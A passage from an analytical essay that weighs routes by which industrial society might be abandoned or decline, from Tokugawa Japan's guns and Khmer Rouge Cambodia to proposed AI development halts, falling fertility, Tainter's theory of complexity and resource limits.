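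Enomoto (2018), in an article also called *Giving Up the Gun*, explains that Japanese historians have rejected the story. Villagers in part of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. In the Matsumoto domain, villagers had more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the warriors had 200. Villagers used the guns mostly to hunt and to scare boars and deer away from crops.

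Gunmaking did decline, because the government restricted production and there were no wars to fight after the last big rebellion in 1637–8. The city of Sakai had 82 gunsmiths at its peak and about 20 by 1715. So Japan's rulers let a military technology stagnate while they had no serious enemies, but they didn't give it up. This was safe only until 1853, when an American fleet under Commodore Perry arrived. The rulers saw that they couldn't defend the country, and they rearmed.

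Cambodia came closest to a forced return to pre-industrial life. The Khmer Rouge, a communist guerrilla army, captured the capital, Phnom Penh, in April 1975 and immediately drove out its inhabitants, probably more than two million people. They abolished money, closed most schools and forced nearly everyone to grow rice and dig canals, largely by hand. Of the country's nearly 8 million people, between 1.5 and 2 million died of hunger, disease, overwork or execution.

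The regime lasted less than four years. After repeated Khmer Rouge attacks across the border, Vietnam invaded with tanks and aircraft and took Phnom Penh in January 1979. Cambodia had been mostly agricultural before the Khmer Rouge took over, and even they planned to export rice, buy machinery with the money and build up industry later. Their rule shows that a government with enough weapons can force people back to the fields, with terrible loss of life. It is weak evidence that anyone could do the same to a large industrial country, where far more people would starve and the army would depend on factories.

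### Why one country cannot do it alone

Japan and Cambodia both faced foreigners with better weapons. Moen points out that Kaczynski's own theory predicts this, since any country that kept its technology would gain an advantage over those that had given it up. A small payoff table shows why, using two countries that each decide whether to keep industry or abandon it. A higher number is better for that country. The numbers are invented and based on the generous assumption that both countries would be happiest living side by side without industry, apart from the temptation to dominate the other.

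| | B keeps industry | B abandons industry |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps industry** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 0 |
| **A abandons industry** | A gets 0, B gets 4 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B keeps its industry, A gets 2 by doing the same and 0 by giving it up. If B gives up its industry, A gets 4 by keeping its own, because it can then take what it wants, and 3 by giving it up too. A is therefore better off keeping its industry whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both keep their industry and get 2, although each would get 3 if both gave it up.

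An enforceable agreement could change this. Suppose a country loses 2.5 points if inspectors catch it secretly keeping its factories. Cheating then brings, on average, 4 points minus 2.5 times the chance of being caught. If that chance is above 40%, cheating brings less than the 3 points for keeping the agreement, so both countries can safely abandon industry.

But someone has to carry out the punishment. To find a hidden factory on another continent and force its owners to close it, inspectors would need ships, radios and modern weapons, and an industry to make them. If one group keeps that industry, the world hasn't given it up, and that group would be tempted to rule everyone else. If nobody keeps it, nobody can stop the first country to cheat. There are also about 195 countries that could cheat. If each had an independent 1% chance of restarting industry in a given year, the chance that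 none did would be only 14%.

The table also overstates the benefit of abandoning industry, because most people don't seem to want to. Kaczynski admitted that people in industrial countries may legally leave and live in the wild, as he did, yet very few go. If the payoff when both countries abandon industry is 1 instead of 3, both prefer the outcome in which they both keep it, so an agreement to abandon it would not be worth enforcing.

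### Stopping AI but keeping the tractors

Proposals to halt advanced AI avoid most of these difficulties because they leave the rest of industry alone. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories didn't stop. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task, to last until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be safe and the public strongly supports developing it.

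In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose one of the strictest prohibitions. Owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring would be illegal. This would shut down or restrict most of the AI industry, but farmers could still drive tractors, and hospitals could still run scanners and order antibiotics.

The temptation to cheat is the same as in the payoff table, and could be stronger, because secretly built AI might bring enormous military power. But enforcement would be more realistic, because the governments policing the ban would keep their satellites, armies and power stations. They would also have fewer places to watch because, as Girard and colleagues note, only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. That advantage will shrink if other countries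 learn to build such machines, or if researchers find ways to train powerful AI on ordinary computers.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. But people who find the pace too fast may want anything from better safety tests to a permanent ban, and the result doesn't show whether they would give up older technology.

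Economists are asking for something milder than a halt. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed a four-sentence open letter when Stanford University's digital economy lab released it on 13 July 2026. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), they warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in much less time, and they want leaders to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, which suggests they don't see the letter as a threat to their businesses.

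In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Such a framework would be a step towards the kind of institution that could enforce a halt, though he did not call for a halt.

None of this points towards de-industrialisation. Even degrowth, the best-known movement for producing and consuming less, doesn't aim at pre-industrial life. Girard and colleagues quote a definition of it as a democratically planned reduction that lightens the burden on the environment and protects well-being. As an example of simpler computing, they describe a student project that ran a web server on a salvaged smartphone with solar power, which still requires factory-made chips. Meanwhile, by the figures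 they cite, the digital sector's energy use was growing by 9% a year, which would double it in about eight years.

These polls and letters are not enough to estimate the probability of a deliberate halt. A majority that wants slower progress may not get it, and a bad accident could change opinion within weeks and lead to a sudden halt. The 10% in the earlier outcome tree was invented, and the polls don't justify replacing it with any particular number.

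### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Industrial society could also decline without anyone choosing it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued on his blog Overcoming Bias that falling fertility could bring innovation almost to a stop. As countries get richer and more alike in culture, people have fewer children, so the world's population will eventually peak and shrink. A smaller population has fewer inventors. It also has fewer customers to cover the cost of an invention, so companies have less reason to do research.

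The first part of this is fairly likely. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gave an 80% probability that the world's population will peak this century. Its central projection was a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. More than half of all countries already had fewer than 2.1 births per woman, roughly the number that keeps a population stable without migration.

A shrinking population could limit all future progress. Suppose that each generation lasts 30 years and is 70% as large as the one before, which corresponds to about 1.4 or 1.5 births per woman, and that innovation is proportional to the number of people. The first generation would then produce 30 years' worth of progress at the starting pace, the next 21, the next 14.7 and so on. Even an infinite number of generations would produce only 30 / (1 − 0.7), or 100 years' worth. If each generation were half the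 size of the last, the total would be 60. If building machines that could replace people required more progress than the total, nobody would ever build them.

Hanson doesn't expect the population to shrink forever, because some groups still have many children. His usual examples are the Amish, a Christian community in North America that restricts its use of modern technology, and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews. Both keep some distance from the surrounding culture, which helps them keep their birth rates high. If those rates stayed high while other populations shrank, their descendants would eventually make up most of humanity and might have little interest in restarting innovation.

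There are about 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years. At that rate they would number 8 billion in a little under 300 years, but conditions would probably change over the more than 14 doublings this requires. Land would become expensive, more young people might leave, and a community that made up half a country could no longer rely on others to govern and defend it.

Even if such groups inherited the Earth, they might not live in pre-industrial conditions. The Haredim mostly live in cities with electricity and modern hospitals. Many Amish refuse to connect their houses to the power grid but run workshops on diesel engines or compressed air and go to hospital when seriously ill. They buy the engines and medicines from the society around them. Without that society, they would have to make such things themselves or give them up, and it isn't obvious which they would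 choose.

AI is the more immediate problem for the argument. Hanson's mechanism links innovation to the number of human minds, but machines now do a growing share of research. If they could do all of it, the number of ideas would depend on how many chips people could make and power, and a falling population might speed up replacement by making workers scarce. Falling fertility would prevent replacement only if AI research stalled well before machines could do all research, and stayed stalled for generations. The UN's 80% is the probability that population peaks, and nobody has credibly estimated the probability that a peak would lead to an end of innovation and then to life without industry.

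### The rising cost of complexity

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter offers a different reason for decline in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by hiring officials, training specialists or keeping a larger army. The benefits are large at first but shrink with each addition. A kingdom's first irrigation canal may double its harvest, while its hundredth may water only a few poor fields and still need an engineer and a tax collector. Eventually, added complexity uses more resources than it brings in. The society then has little to spare when a drought or an invasion comes, and people may be better off letting it collapse.

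One of Tainter's examples is the Roman denarius, a silver coin that contained less and less silver between the first and third centuries. He attributes this to the growing cost of running the empire. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, 2018) points out that he never mentions another possible cause, that the Romans were exhausting their mines in Spain. The paper also cites a list of about 210 theories of why Rome fell.

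They also turned Tainter's idea into a simulation. In its simplest form, an economy of size *E* uses up a stock of resources *R*, and part of the economy wears out each year:

change in *R* = −*a* × *R* × *E*

change in *E* = *a* × *R* × *E* − *b* × *E*

The economy grows as long as *a* × *R* is larger than *b*. With invented values of 0.5 for *a* and 0.1 for *b*, it grows until only a fifth of the resources are left and then shrinks. The fuller version adds pollution and a "bureaucracy", which includes everyone who doesn't produce goods, such as priests and soldiers. In most runs of this version, the economy shrinks faster than it grew, because the bureaucracy keeps drawing from it while the resources run out. Cutting the bureaucracy afterwards doesn't restore the earlier prosperity.

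The simulation fits Tainter's account, but it was almost bound to produce a decline because it treats resources as a stock that people use up and can't replace. Bardi and colleagues didn't try to measure the world's actual resources, so their model gives neither a date nor a probability. Tainter's theory doesn't provide either of these. Using it as a forecast would require showing how close today's societies are to the point where extra complexity stops bringing a net benefit, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

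Modern societies also have software, which Rome lacked. If complexity means paying more and more people to coordinate one another's work, software that does the coordinating could make it cheaper. Replacing officials this way would postpone the collapse Tainter describes, so replacing human workers would be part of the reason industry survived. But computing also requires a lot of resources. Girard and colleagues describe devices that contain up to 50 chemical elements and depend on mines, factories and cables all over the world.

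A decline might also stop well before pre-industrial conditions. Bardi and colleagues mention a theory that the rising cost of extracting oil brought down the Soviet Union in 1991. Many people became much poorer when the country broke up, but its successor states kept their railways and power stations. Even if world income per person fell by 1% every year, it would take about 250 years to return to its 1820 level.

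### Running short of resources

The best-known forecast of resource limits is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study of population, industry, food, pollution and raw materials. In its standard scenario, industry and population grow until resources become too expensive to extract, and both decline before 2100. The researchers presented their scenarios as illustrations of how the world system behaves and did not assign them probabilities.

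The important quantity for energy is how much people get back for each unit they use to obtain it. If a well returns 20 units of energy for each unit used in drilling and pumping, 95% of its output is left for everything else. At a return of 10 the share is 90%, at 5 it is 80%, and at 2 it is only 50%. A fall from 20 to 10 therefore hardly matters, while a fall from 5 to 2 would leave much less for hospitals and farms. People generally use the easiest deposits first, so returns from a given fuel tend to fall over time unless technology improves fast enough to compensate.

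The world is unlikely to run out of fuel this century. BP's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2021) put the world's proved coal reserves at 139 years of production at the 2020 rate. Sunlight and wind won't run out either, although solar panels and wind turbines require metals and have to be replaced every few decades. Burning all that coal would do great damage to the climate, which is a better reason to worry about it than scarcity.

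Metals could become a tighter limit for electronics. According to Girard and colleagues, people threw away about 54 million tons of electronic equipment in 2020, and recyclers processed only 17% of it. Many devices contain so little of each metal that recovering it costs more than mining it. If some of these metals became very scarce, makers of advanced chips would probably struggle long before makers of ploughs, water pumps or simple electric motors. The result would be a plateau in which AI stopped improving but people still had electric lights and tractors.
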